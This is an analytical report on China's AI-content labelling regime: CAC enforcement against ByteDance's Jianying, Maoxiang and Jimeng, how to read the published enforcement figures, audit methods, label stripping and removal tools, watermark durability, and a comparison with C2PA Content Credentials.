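A producer who wants to omit an AI label has to weigh the viewers the label might drive away against the risk of a penalty. In February 2026 the CAC publicised penalties against accounts that had posted unlabelled AI content. On 28 April it announced action against three products that make AI content, all run by Douyin's owner, ByteDance. Jianying is a popular video editor, Maoxiang lets users create and talk to AI characters, and Jimeng AI generates images and videos. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) gives their English names as CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina.

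### What the CAC disclosed

The CAC said recent inspections had found that the three products did not label AI-generated content effectively. According to TechNode, the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services and the Labelling Measures. MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026) reports that the CAC directed its local offices to summon the operators. The local offices also ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

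Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of these measures. The description of the fault is just as brief. A product that does not label "effectively" might add no label at all, print one below the minimum size, or leave the "AIGC" entry out of its files. What could go wrong also depends on the product:

- Jianying exports finished videos, which need words in the opening frame and a metadata entry. Its users mix camera footage with synthetic shots, so the software has to keep track of whether a project contains any AI material.
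- Jimeng's downloaded pictures need a large enough visible label as well as the metadata entry.
- Maoxiang can cover its written conversations with a standing notice, but a picture or recording that a user saves from the app needs its own labels.

Some of these faults would matter much more than others. Maoxiang users chose an app for AI characters and probably know that no person is replying. A missing metadata entry in Jimeng's videos would affect every platform that later received them. The CAC gave one finding for all three products, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of fault it found.

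The penalties for staff are also hard to interpret. Jiang refers to "strict penalties on responsible personnel", while TechNode reports "stricter accountability", which could mean internal discipline at ByteDance. Neither source mentions a fine on the company.

A correction order does not show that the company has complied. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China listed ByteDance's chatbot Doubao among several services that had strengthened their labelling, but it did not mention Jianying, Maoxiang or Jimeng. The simplest check would be to export a new clip from each product and look at the clip's opening frame and metadata.

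### Why a generator matters more than a post

Adding metadata at the generator has a wider effect than hiding one unlabelled video, because every platform that receives the generator's files can then show a confirmed notice without having to trust the uploader or a detector.

Suppose users post one million videos from a single generator on other companies' platforms. When a file has no metadata, 30% of uploaders declare that they used AI, and the platforms' detectors find 80% of the undeclared videos. If the generator writes metadata, it survives in 80% of uploads. These rates are illustrative.

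| Generator's practice | Confirmed notice | Possible notice | Suspected notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes no metadata | 0 | 300,000 | 560,000 | 140,000 |
| Writes metadata | 800,000 | 60,000 | 112,000 | 28,000 |

One correction at one company adds notices to 112,000 more videos. To achieve the same result post by post, regulators would have to find 112,000 videos that the platforms' detectors had missed. The correction also means 448,000 fewer videos depend on a detector's estimate.

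This matters more because ByteDance owns both Jimeng and Douyin. It could recognise Jimeng videos on Douyin even without a standard metadata entry, for example by comparing them with its records. Its competitors Xiaohongshu and Kuaishou cannot do that, so if ByteDance omits the entry, they have to detect the videos themselves and take the blame for mistakes.

Platforms still have much to do even when regulators act against generators. Such action does not affect videos that people have already downloaded, and someone determined to deceive can use a foreign generator or run a model on their own computer. A fake disaster video can also cause panic within hours, so a platform has to act on it long before an inspector could trace it to the company whose tool made it.

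### Penalties from other laws

Because the Labelling Measures set no penalties of their own, the CAC cited them in April together with two instruments that provide sanctions.

One of these is the Interim Measures, whose Article 21 refers first to the penalties in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. If no statute provides a penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The article sets no fine of its own. The warnings and correction orders that ByteDance received are among the milder of these penalties.

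The other is the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. It does provide for fines, but the amount depends on which article a company has broken, and press accounts of the April notice do not name one, so it is impossible to work out what ByteDance risked. It is also unclear how well the law fits a missing label, because its penalties mainly concern matters such as insecure networks, mishandled personal data and the spread of prohibited information. An AI picture of a bowl of fruit, for example, involves none of these even if it is unlabelled.

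The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are more specific, allowing a fine of up to 100,000 yuan for unlabelled synthetic information. Even the maximum would be negligible for a company of ByteDance's size. The press accounts do not list these rules among those cited against ByteDance, but the rules give the clearest indication of how large a fine for a missing label might be.

The threat of losing a product could matter far more. In its September notice, the CAC described websites and apps whose AI agents displayed sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Those that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. If regulators handled labelling the same way, ByteDance would have good reason to correct Jianying as soon as it received the order. But those services had broken rules on content, and labelling their material would not have made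 it lawful.

### The published totals

The CAC published its first large set of labelling cases on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026). By then, the Measures had been in force for more than five months. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls the cases the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling requirement.

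The campaign led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). These are the published figures most closely tied to missing labels, but the violations TechNode lists are invented stories, impersonation of public figures and malicious reports of false incidents. Most of these posts would have been unlawful even with a label, so these figures are weak evidence of how often regulators act against harmless posts that only lack a label.

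A much larger figure, 98,000 accounts, comes from a CAC statement of 3 May. The statement's Chinese headline, which the financial news site Yicai reproduced, concerns "self-media" accounts that fail to indicate their sources properly. Self-media accounts are run by individuals and small outfits instead of established news organisations. The headline of the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes all 98,000 cases to missing AI labels, which were not the statement's subject.

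*Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists three kinds of violation among the 98,000 cases: news without a source, AI content without a label, and staged scenes not marked as fiction. The AI examples were videos of primates protecting their young from crocodiles and of dogs cooking. Other accounts had staged scenes of discrimination against delivery drivers. *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (MLex, 2026) describes the same mix. Neither article gives a separate number for missing AI labels, which could account for most of the cases or very few.

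The OECD entry also describes the authorities as "removing" the accounts, while Li and MLex write that the accounts were penalised. The difference matters because the CAC uses the same Chinese word, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), for both silencing and closing an account.

The February total of 13,421 accounts and the later total of 98,000 cover different violations, so comparing them does not show how action against unlabelled AI content changed. A reader relying on the OECD headline would wrongly infer a sevenfold increase. On 27 July the Cyberspace Administration of China published another notice under the same headline as its May notice. It reported action against 3,704 accounts and more than 48,000 corrections to short videos with wrong or missing labels. All of its examples concerned current affairs, such as posts that attributed news only to "foreign media" or "rumours online", and none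 involved a missing AI label.

### The AI-misuse campaign

The largest totals come from a national campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. On 2 September the CAC reported that it had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents these as totals for the campaign, but the Chinese notice gives them in an account of the second phase.

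These figures almost certainly cover the second phase alone. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), the first phase had already removed more than 6 million items, more than the supposed total for the whole campaign. It also dealt with over 26,000 accounts and 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. Together, the two phases removed at least 11.6 million items.

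Very little of this can be attributed to the labelling rules. The September notice describes seven groups of cases:

- bizarre AI versions of literary classics, which the notice calls "digital swill"
- false information, including invented disaster scenes
- impersonation with swapped faces and voices
- violent or vulgar material
- content that harms minors
- software that runs fake accounts automatically
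- AI products with sexual or otherwise harmful content

The notice does not cite a missing label as the reason for action in any of these groups. A label might have made the disaster scenes less convincing, but the violent cartoons would still have been unsuitable for children.

The table shows how little the totals have in common:

| Announcement | Accounts | Items | Violations covered | Separate figure for missing AI labels |
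|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 13,421 | 543,000 removed | Unlabelled AI content, much of it deceptive | Partly |
| 3 May | Over 98,000 | Not given | Uncited sources, missing AI labels, unmarked fiction | No |
| 27 July | 3,704 | 48,000 corrected | Improperly sourced current affairs | No |
| AI-misuse campaign, first phase | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million removed | Misuse of AI in general | No |
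| AI-misuse campaign, second phase | Over 49,000 | 5.61 million removed | Misuse of AI in general | No |

The rows can't be reliably added up because the CAC could have counted the same account in both the May statement and the campaign's first phase. The July figures for short videos also lack a separate count for AI content.

### Counts without a denominator

None of these announcements gives the number of AI posts published or the number inspectors examined, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from the violation counts, however precisely violations are defined.

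The 543,000 items removed in February do not show how common labelling is, even if every one of them lacked a required label. If people had published 100 million AI posts and 1% lacked a label, the authorities would have caught 54% of the one million violations. If half the posts lacked a label, the same number of removals would be about 1% of 50 million violations.

The February removals, which covered several platforms, equal about 6% of the 9 million posts that Xiaohongshu alone receives in a day. The second phase of the AI-misuse campaign removed the equivalent of about 15 hours of posts on Xiaohongshu. These comparisons suggest that removals affect a small part of what people publish, but most posts on Xiaohongshu are presumably not AI-generated, and many of the AI-generated ones may be correctly labelled.

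Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. A higher total could mean that more people are leaving out labels, that inspectors searched harder, or that the CAC counted more kinds of violation. A lower total could mean that enforcement has worked and there are fewer violations to report.

Large numbers of deceptive AI posts were still reaching major platforms without labels in February. Almost eight months after the rules took effect, inspectors found faults in three products of one of China's largest technology companies, which had the money and staff to comply. Smaller generation services probably did not do much better, but the CAC has not published how many services it inspected or how many passed.

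### What an independent audit would measure

Generation services are the easier part to audit, because the auditor knows that everything they produce is synthetic. An auditor could generate a fixed set of texts, pictures, recordings and videos with each service and export them by every available route, such as downloading, copying and sharing directly to a platform. The auditor would then check whether each file had a large enough visible label and a correct "AIGC" entry.

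Testing a few hundred files per service would be enough to detect all but rare faults. If 300 randomly chosen exports from Jimeng contained no errors, the auditor could be 95% confident that Jimeng's failure rate for that kind of export was below about 1%. Repeating the test after an order like the one in April would show whether the company had complied.

To test a platform, the auditor could upload AI-generated files, some with intact metadata, some with only a declaration from the uploader, and some with neither. The auditor would also need to upload genuine photographs and human writing to measure how often the platform flags them by mistake. CCTV's June test of upload forms was more limited.

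However, Article 10 of the Labelling Measures requires users to declare AI content, so an auditor who uploads a synthetic video without a declaration breaks the rule they are testing. An outside researcher would probably need the CAC's permission, even for a harmless video.

Test uploads show how a platform treats the auditor's files, which may not resemble what its users post. To estimate the share of users' AI posts that lack a notice, the auditor needs a random sample of those posts. If the share is about 30%, a sample of roughly 900 AI posts would give an estimate accurate to within 3 percentage points. If one post in ten is AI-generated, the auditor would have to draw about 9,000 posts to find that many.

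Identifying the AI-generated posts among the 9,000 is harder than drawing the sample. Reviewers who judge by eye will miss the most convincing fakes, as journalists probably did when they tested Xiaohongshu and WeChat. The auditor could ask uploaders for source files and ask generation services to compare the posts with their logs, but only the authorities could compel them to comply.

Platforms could publish monthly counts of each notice without any audit, because they already have to record in the metadata which of the three notices applies to each AI post they identify. The counts would show how often platforms receive usable metadata and how often they depend on uploaders or detectors. If action against generators is working, the share of confirmed notices should rise. The counts would leave out AI posts that the platform missed.

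An audit should report its results by views as well as by posts. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 AI videos and puts a notice on 990 of them, but the other ten attract half of all views. Its failure rate is 1% by posts but 50% by views.

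## Removal and loss of labels

An audit can count the AI posts that lack a notice, but the remedy depends on why the notice is missing. A heavier penalty for uploaders, for example, would not help if an app discards metadata when it compresses a video. The main causes disable different parts of the Chinese system:

| Cause | What fails | What could still catch the post |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling strips the file's data | The platform's metadata check | Declaration, visible label, detection, or a watermark if the generator added one |
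| The tool never added a label | The generation service's duty to label | Declaration or detection |
| The uploader does not declare AI use | The user's duty under Article 10 | Intact metadata, visible label or detection |
| Someone removes the label on purpose | The metadata check and often detection | A watermark, or complaints from viewers |

These causes often combine. When an uploader does not declare the use of AI, it stays hidden only if the metadata entry is also missing and the platform does not detect it.

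### Loss without intent to deceive

Metadata often disappears when people share a file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on ways to establish where media come from, attributes this to screenshots and the upload systems of some social media sites. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, states that social media platforms "routinely strip metadata on upload". Platforms in China have a legal reason to keep the metadata, since they must read the labeling entry in it and add their own details.

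A metadata entry is less likely to survive each additional time a file moves between apps. If each transfer preserves the entry 80% of the time (an illustrative rate), it survives three transfers about 51% of the time. Platforms can replace some lost entries, because a platform that shows a notice that content is possibly or suspected to be AI-generated must also write a new entry.

The notice that opened the CAC's April 2026 campaign, translated in gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists failures of "mutual recognition across platforms" as faults, alongside labels of the wrong size, position or transparency. The notice does not specify which company is responsible when a label is lost between two platforms.

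Some AI-generated files are never labeled in the first place. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks and AI oversight, notes that watermarking depends on model providers' cooperation, so it doesn't cover providers that decline or models that people run themselves.

Foreign tools may also mark their files in another format. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists the marks in its test files before they were uploaded to four social media platforms. An image from Meta's generator had the metadata value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" but no visible watermark. Software that checks only for an "AIGC" entry would miss this value, but a Chinese platform could still treat it as a trace of generation and show a notice that the image is suspected to be AI-generated.

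When a host plays an AI-generated clip during a livestream, the platform receives the live picture rather than the original file, so it has no metadata to check. Unless the host declares the clip, the platform can identify it as AI-generated only through a visible label, a detector or a viewer's complaint. In 2025, shortly before the Labelling Measures took effect, hosts on Douyin and Kuaishou sold chilli seeds with footage of enormous, neatly hanging fruit. Most told a reporter that what buyers saw was what they would get, according to 环球网's *法治在线丨9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识*. A security expert noticed a person in the footage stepping backwards through the plants, a typical fault in AI video.

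### The market in label removal

By May 2025, people were already teaching others how to avoid platforms' AI tags, according to China National Radio. The lessons were part of a business in which account owners attracted followers with AI-generated videos, then sold goods, courses or the accounts themselves.

A year later, a reporter found dozens of removal products on a second-hand trading site, most costing 1 to 10 yuan. Southern Metropolis Daily's *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (2026) also describes a paid app marketed as a teleprompter. It charged 19.8 yuan a month and rewarded members for recruiting others.

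The reporter tested several of these products with AI-generated pictures of handmade jewellery. The reporter first posted the original pictures on several social platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated, and every platform labelled them within ten minutes. After treatment, the same pictures appeared without a notice. The platforms also did not label a treated picture that had originally carried a visible "AI生成" mark. Within days, the invented jewellery brand had gained a few followers, and one person had asked how to buy the earrings.

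The test used too few sets of pictures to estimate a failure rate, but it showed that the platforms could label undeclared AI images when nobody had tampered with them. Experts told the newspaper that routine screening relies mainly on metadata and other superficial signals, because examining every picture closely would be expensive and slow down uploads. If so, the detection that Article 6 treats as a fallback often depends on the same evidence as the metadata check, and removing the metadata can defeat both.

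The enforcement cases that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 12 February 2026 included Xiaohongshu accounts that shared tutorials and software for removing labels, and shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo that sold them. The authorities "dealt with" the accounts, and the products were taken off sale. The case summary mentions no fines.

The April campaign explicitly targeted removal tutorials and services. In July the CAC reported that the first phase had taken more than 1,300 unlawful AI products off sale. It did not give a figure for removal tools, and the campaign also covered other products, such as tools for corrupting AI training data. Huawei's app store added a special check of AI services' registration and labelling. Southern Metropolis Daily reported in June that the authorities had punished some sellers and tutorial writers, but its reporter still found dozens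 of products four months after the February cases. The CAC's September notice on the second phase includes no case of label removal.

Article 10 of the Labelling Measures bans tools for removing labels, but the penalty has to come from another law. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily, said that advertising a product as a way to avoid AI detection shows malicious intent, even if the seller calls it a photo editor. In serious cases, sellers who know that a buyer will use the tool for fraud, rumours or false evidence may be committing the crime of assisting online criminal activity. A criminal charge is a much more serious threat than losing a product listing, but prosecutors would have to prove what the seller knew.

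Services that remove labels also exist outside China. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found about half a dozen websites offering to remove the visible mark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2. 404 Media tested three of them, and all three worked.

### How well watermarks survive

A watermark can serve as a backup for metadata. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark Google puts in all its AI-generated images, cites how easily metadata can be removed as a reason to use one.

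The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* compares several designs:

| Content | How the mark gets in | Reported durability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model favours certain words | Fragile when someone paraphrases |
| Text | A secret key guides the choice of words | Survives edits to about 40% of the text |
| Image | The generator's final stage adds it | Over 90% after cropping away 90% of the picture |
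| Image | Google's separate network adds it | Over 99% after common edits |
| Image | Another separate network adds it | Survives printing and photographing |

The figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. But they suggest that image watermarks can survive much of the processing involved in normal sharing, including screenshots, which destroy metadata.

In *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the University of Waterloo reported that its researchers could deliberately remove any AI image watermark without knowing its design, or even whether the image had one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence, warns that a watermark that survives compression may not survive when software regenerates the image with the same meaning. It also concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows how it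 works.

The tools on sale in China seem to be much cruder. Zheng Jianpeng, the technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, told Southern Metropolis Daily that they would not remove a true hidden watermark. This is one expert's opinion, not a test result. If he is right, a widely used watermark would survive many tools that cost a few yuan, though a capable researcher could still remove it.

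Watermarks also hold much less information than metadata. Some designs carry a single bit, which shows that the mark is present but not which company added it. One carries about 100 bits, enough for 12 Latin letters at eight bits each. A Chinese generation service could use such a mark to hold a short reference number for its full record of the item. *Media Integrity and Authentication* similarly recommends using watermarks to recover lost metadata, but warns that detection errors increase if people watermark the same item too many times. Platforms therefore could not each add a mark as they now update the "AIGC" entry.

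### False labels on genuine photographs

Because signatures are optional, someone can also attach an AI label to a real photograph to discredit it, and a platform may not recognise the forgery. Article 10 bans forgery, but none of the cases the CAC published in February and September involved a false label on genuine material. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that forgery is rare, because viewers who see a confirmed notice on a real photograph have little reason to report it.

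An expert on AI labelling told Southern Metropolis Daily that the standard's reserved security fields can expose tampering. This works only if generation services fill in the fields and platforms check them. As long as many legitimate entries have no signature, a missing signature is not proof of tampering. Platforms could show a weaker notice for unsigned entries, but regulators would probably have to change Article 6 first.

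*From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains that a signature should fail if anyone alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive considerable alteration. If a company signs the exact contents of a video, the signature no longer matches once a platform compresses the file, even though nobody has acted dishonestly. A content fingerprint that still matches after compression avoids this problem, but it may also match after small deliberate changes.

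A watermark alone does not solve the problem, because forgers can sometimes copy one from an AI-generated picture into a genuine one. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the detector then finds a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture.

Shared provider codes would help a platform reject an entry that names a nonexistent company, but would not expose a forger who copies a real company's code. Platforms could also share detectors, so that Xiaohongshu could read a watermark added by Jimeng. However, the more companies have a detector, the greater the risk that an attacker obtains it and learns how to defeat the watermark.

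*PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a forgery-resistant watermark for AI images that anyone can verify without relying on the generator's service. The paper warns that stronger verification can make media easier to trace, which may be undesirable where people need anonymity. This concern is especially relevant in China, where platforms must verify users' identities.

Cooperation would have to extend beyond China to cover foreign generators. Li Wenlong, a law professor at Zhejiang University, calls for this cooperation in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026), but notes that international bodies have struggled to lead it.

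Even a perfectly secure entry can mislead viewers. Suppose a witness uses an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of an accident. The tool may add a valid entry with `Label` "1", since the standard has no separate value for edited material. The platform would then tell viewers that the photograph is AI-generated, and a signature on the entry would only make the platform more confident in that notice.

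### Whether evasion defeats the purpose

Supporters of labelling can reply that labels need only work for ordinary users, not determined deceivers. This is consistent with the official aims, since the Cyberspace Administration of China said the Labelling Measures would "reduce" the harm from misuse, not that they would eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise compares watermarks and metadata to fingerprints, which help investigators even though people can tamper with them.

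Labels can also help researchers measure how much AI content is in circulation, even if some are missing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* suggests using watermarks in this way on music streaming services and sites for scientific papers. Removal would make such counts too low, but they could still show a rising trend if the removal rate stayed about the same.

The reply is weaker if removing labels takes little determination. Someone who pays 19.8 yuan a month to remove them and posts 50 AI videos a day would pay about 0.013 yuan per video. That price deters almost nobody, so deterrence depends on the risk of a penalty.

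Many people who remove labels may not intend to deceive anyone. In August 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a hidden watermark for some text from its Claude models. Within a week, US searches for AI watermark removers rose by 60%, according to SUN Media's *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識* (2026). One new removal tool reportedly gained 8,500 users in a day, although nobody had independently tested whether such tools worked. Some users objected that the watermark could also mark text that Claude had only proofread or translated. A label that distinguished editing from generation would address that objection and might reduce the demand for removal.

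Notices work best on posts whose makers gain nothing by hiding the use of AI. Someone who shares a synthetic video of a cat cooking dinner has little reason to buy a removal tool, and the notice can keep viewers from making a harmless mistake. A seller advertising jewellery that does not exist has a financial reason to remove the label, and doing so misleads ordinary users.

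## C2PA Content Credentials compared with the Chinese labels

The Chinese standard lets companies leave their "AIGC" entries unsigned, so anyone with basic editing software can forge one. Content Credentials, the leading industry format outside China, always include a digital signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the format. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, according to C2PA's news page.

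The two systems also began with different aims. Chinese regulators wanted platforms to tell users which posts are AI-generated, while C2PA wanted to let creators and publishers show where a file came from and how it had changed, whether or not anyone had used AI.

### How a Content Credential works

The current specification is version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). An AI image generator that supports it makes a record in five steps:

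1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when it was new and which software made it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the bytes reserved for the record itself, and adds the hash as another assertion. This "hard binding" ties the record to that exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key.

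The software then embeds the whole package, called a manifest, in the file or stores it elsewhere.

The assertion that matters most for AI labelling describes how the file came into being. For a picture from GEN-A, the imaginary generator in the earlier example, a simplified version would be:

```
{"action":"c2pa.created",
"when":"2026-11-02T09:15:00Z",
"softwareAgent":{"name":"GEN-A"},
"digitalSourceType":"trainedAlgorithmicMedia"}
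```

The last value means a model created the whole picture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) lists others, including one for a photograph enhanced with generative AI and one for human edits. A generator can also record the model's name, the prompt and the part of the picture that AI changed. The Chinese `Label` field makes none of these distinctions.

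If someone edits the picture in software that supports the format, the software adds a second manifest and keeps the first. The new manifest refers to the earlier version and lists the changes. Only the newest manifest has a hash that matches the current file. A viewer can confirm that nobody has altered the earlier manifest, but needs a copy of the earlier picture to compare the two.

### What a check reveals

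Software called a validator checks a record by recomputing the file's hash, testing the signature with the signer's public key, and tracing the certificate to an authority on a list that C2PA maintains. Certified generators must use a certificate from one of these authorities, according to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the format.

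Checking a Content Credential gives the result "trusted" if the record is intact and the signer is on the trust list. A "valid" result requires only that the record is intact, whether or not the signer is on the list. Anyone can therefore sign a file, but a signature from someone who isn't on the list is less trustworthy.

If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The failure does not show what changed, so a picture that a platform has shrunk fails in the same way as one where a forger has swapped a face.

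When the validator finds no record, either the software that made the file never added one or something removed it later. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

C2PA uses "soft bindings" to recover manifests that have been removed from content. A soft binding is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content, and a validator can use either to look up the manifest in an online repository. This works only if the signer stored a copy there and the validator can read that particular watermark or fingerprint. Only one of the fingerprints on C2PA's approved list is an open standard covering several media, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), and most of the others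 are proprietary services. A platform would therefore need access to several companies' tools. The same difficulty led Chinese regulators to prefer plain metadata.

### One AI image in both systems

Suppose GEN-A makes a picture of a flooded metro station. For the Chinese market, it prints a visible label at the edge and writes an "AIGC" entry with `Label` "1". PLAT-B reads the entry, shows a confirmed notice and adds its own name. For other markets, GEN-A signs a C2PA manifest instead. Platforms in those markets may show a label, offer an icon that opens the manifest, or show nothing.

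A user then brightens the picture in a program that keeps the metadata but does not support Content Credentials. The "AIGC" entry is still "1", so PLAT-B correctly continues to show a confirmed notice. The C2PA check now fails, although the picture is still AI-generated. A platform could treat the broken record as a clue that the picture is synthetic, but no longer as proof.

C2PA is more reliable than the Chinese label when a forger copies a C2PA record or an "AIGC" entry into a genuine photograph of a flood. The C2PA check exposes the forgery because the hash in the record does not match the photograph, whereas PLAT-B accepts the unsigned "AIGC" entry and tells viewers that the photograph is AI-generated.

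A screenshot of an AI-generated image keeps neither the C2PA Content Credentials nor the metadata label required by Chinese law. Chinese law then requires the platform to consider the uploader's declaration and any signs that the content was AI-generated. The C2PA specification does not require platforms to do this.

| Question | Chinese labels | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | The generation service, then each platform | A camera, generator or editing program, using a signer's key |
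| What does it record? | AI status, companies' names and item numbers | Origin, tools, edits and any AI use that the signer reports |
| Does tampering show? | Only if companies add optional security data | Usually, for the parts of the file that the hash covers |
| Can it certify a real photograph? | No | Yes, if the camera or phone supports it |
| What does the public see by default? | A notice beside the post, and often a label in the content | Nothing, unless a platform or website displays the record |
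| Who can compel its use? | The CAC and other regulators | Not C2PA, though a government can require such records |

Camera makers already let users certify photographs. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and Sony launched a camcorder that supports them for video in July 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that YouTube has used these credentials to tell viewers that footage was "Captured with a camera".

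A mark of this kind would be useful where most items are AI-generated, as with Chinese micro-dramas. But it proves less than viewers may assume, because someone can photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen with a signing camera, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph.

### Weaknesses in the signed record

C2PA states on its website that any modification breaks the cryptographic link and signals tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had left the location outside the protected part of the file, which the specification allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed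 picture without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

In the most serious example, Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of C2PA's certified validators still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because a check can reveal to an outside party whose files someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them.

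C2PA (2025) says it deliberately built on established technologies, such as the X.509 certificates that websites also use. The researchers agree that the underlying cryptography is sound and attribute the weaknesses to how C2PA combined the parts. Their altered files show that the attacks work, but not how often anyone uses them. An unsigned "AIGC" entry is still easier to forge because it requires no exploit.

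A record can also fail as it ages. C2PA (2026) promises in its specification that people can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. Archives and courts that rely on such records need them to stay valid for much longer than a year.

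C2PA launched a certification programme for products in June 2025. To start quickly, organisers first let applicants declare that they met the requirements, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Applicants also submit documentation and answer questions from staff. Golaszewski and colleagues report that nobody examines the product's functions or source code, although C2PA presents certification as an independent signal of correct implementation. Two certified validators have produced conflicting results, which supports their criticism.

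### How platforms outside China use the records

A reliable signature helps viewers only if platforms read it and display the result. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested this by publishing 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label files from their own generators.

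In a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The files were a fairly easy test because they came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, so the rates could be lower for content made with tools from less cooperative companies.

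Results varied with the generator as well as the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, the news industry's standards body for metadata. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials. It used an unsigned IPTC field instead. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A single compulsory format like "AIGC" should prevent this failure.

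Platforms also discard the record after reading it. In a 2025 Washington Post test, reposted by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept a video's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see this. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data internally without displaying it. Sometimes the record is lost before the video reaches a platform. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop and then uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services use.

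Written policies are also uneven. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) searched the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they governed AI content. Most of those focused on disclosure and on applying existing content rules to AI material, while fewer dealt with ownership or payment. The study covers only what companies published, so it cannot show whether they followed their policies, and its data predate the Labelling Measures taking effect.

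YouTube has since moved closer to the Chinese approach. In May 2026 it began adding labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not disclosed, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label now appears directly below a long video or on top of a short one. Creators can change a label they think is wrong, with some exceptions. For example, they cannot change it when C2PA data shows that the content is fully AI-generated or when they used YouTube's own AI tools.

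Like Article 6 of the Labelling Measures, YouTube's policy gives metadata more weight than a detector's estimate. But YouTube lets creators correct a detector's mistake themselves, whereas Tang had to go to court over a Chinese platform's decision. A dishonest creator can also remove a correct label this way. YouTube says a label alone affects neither recommendations nor earnings, so creators have less reason to hide AI use unless they expect viewers to avoid labelled videos.

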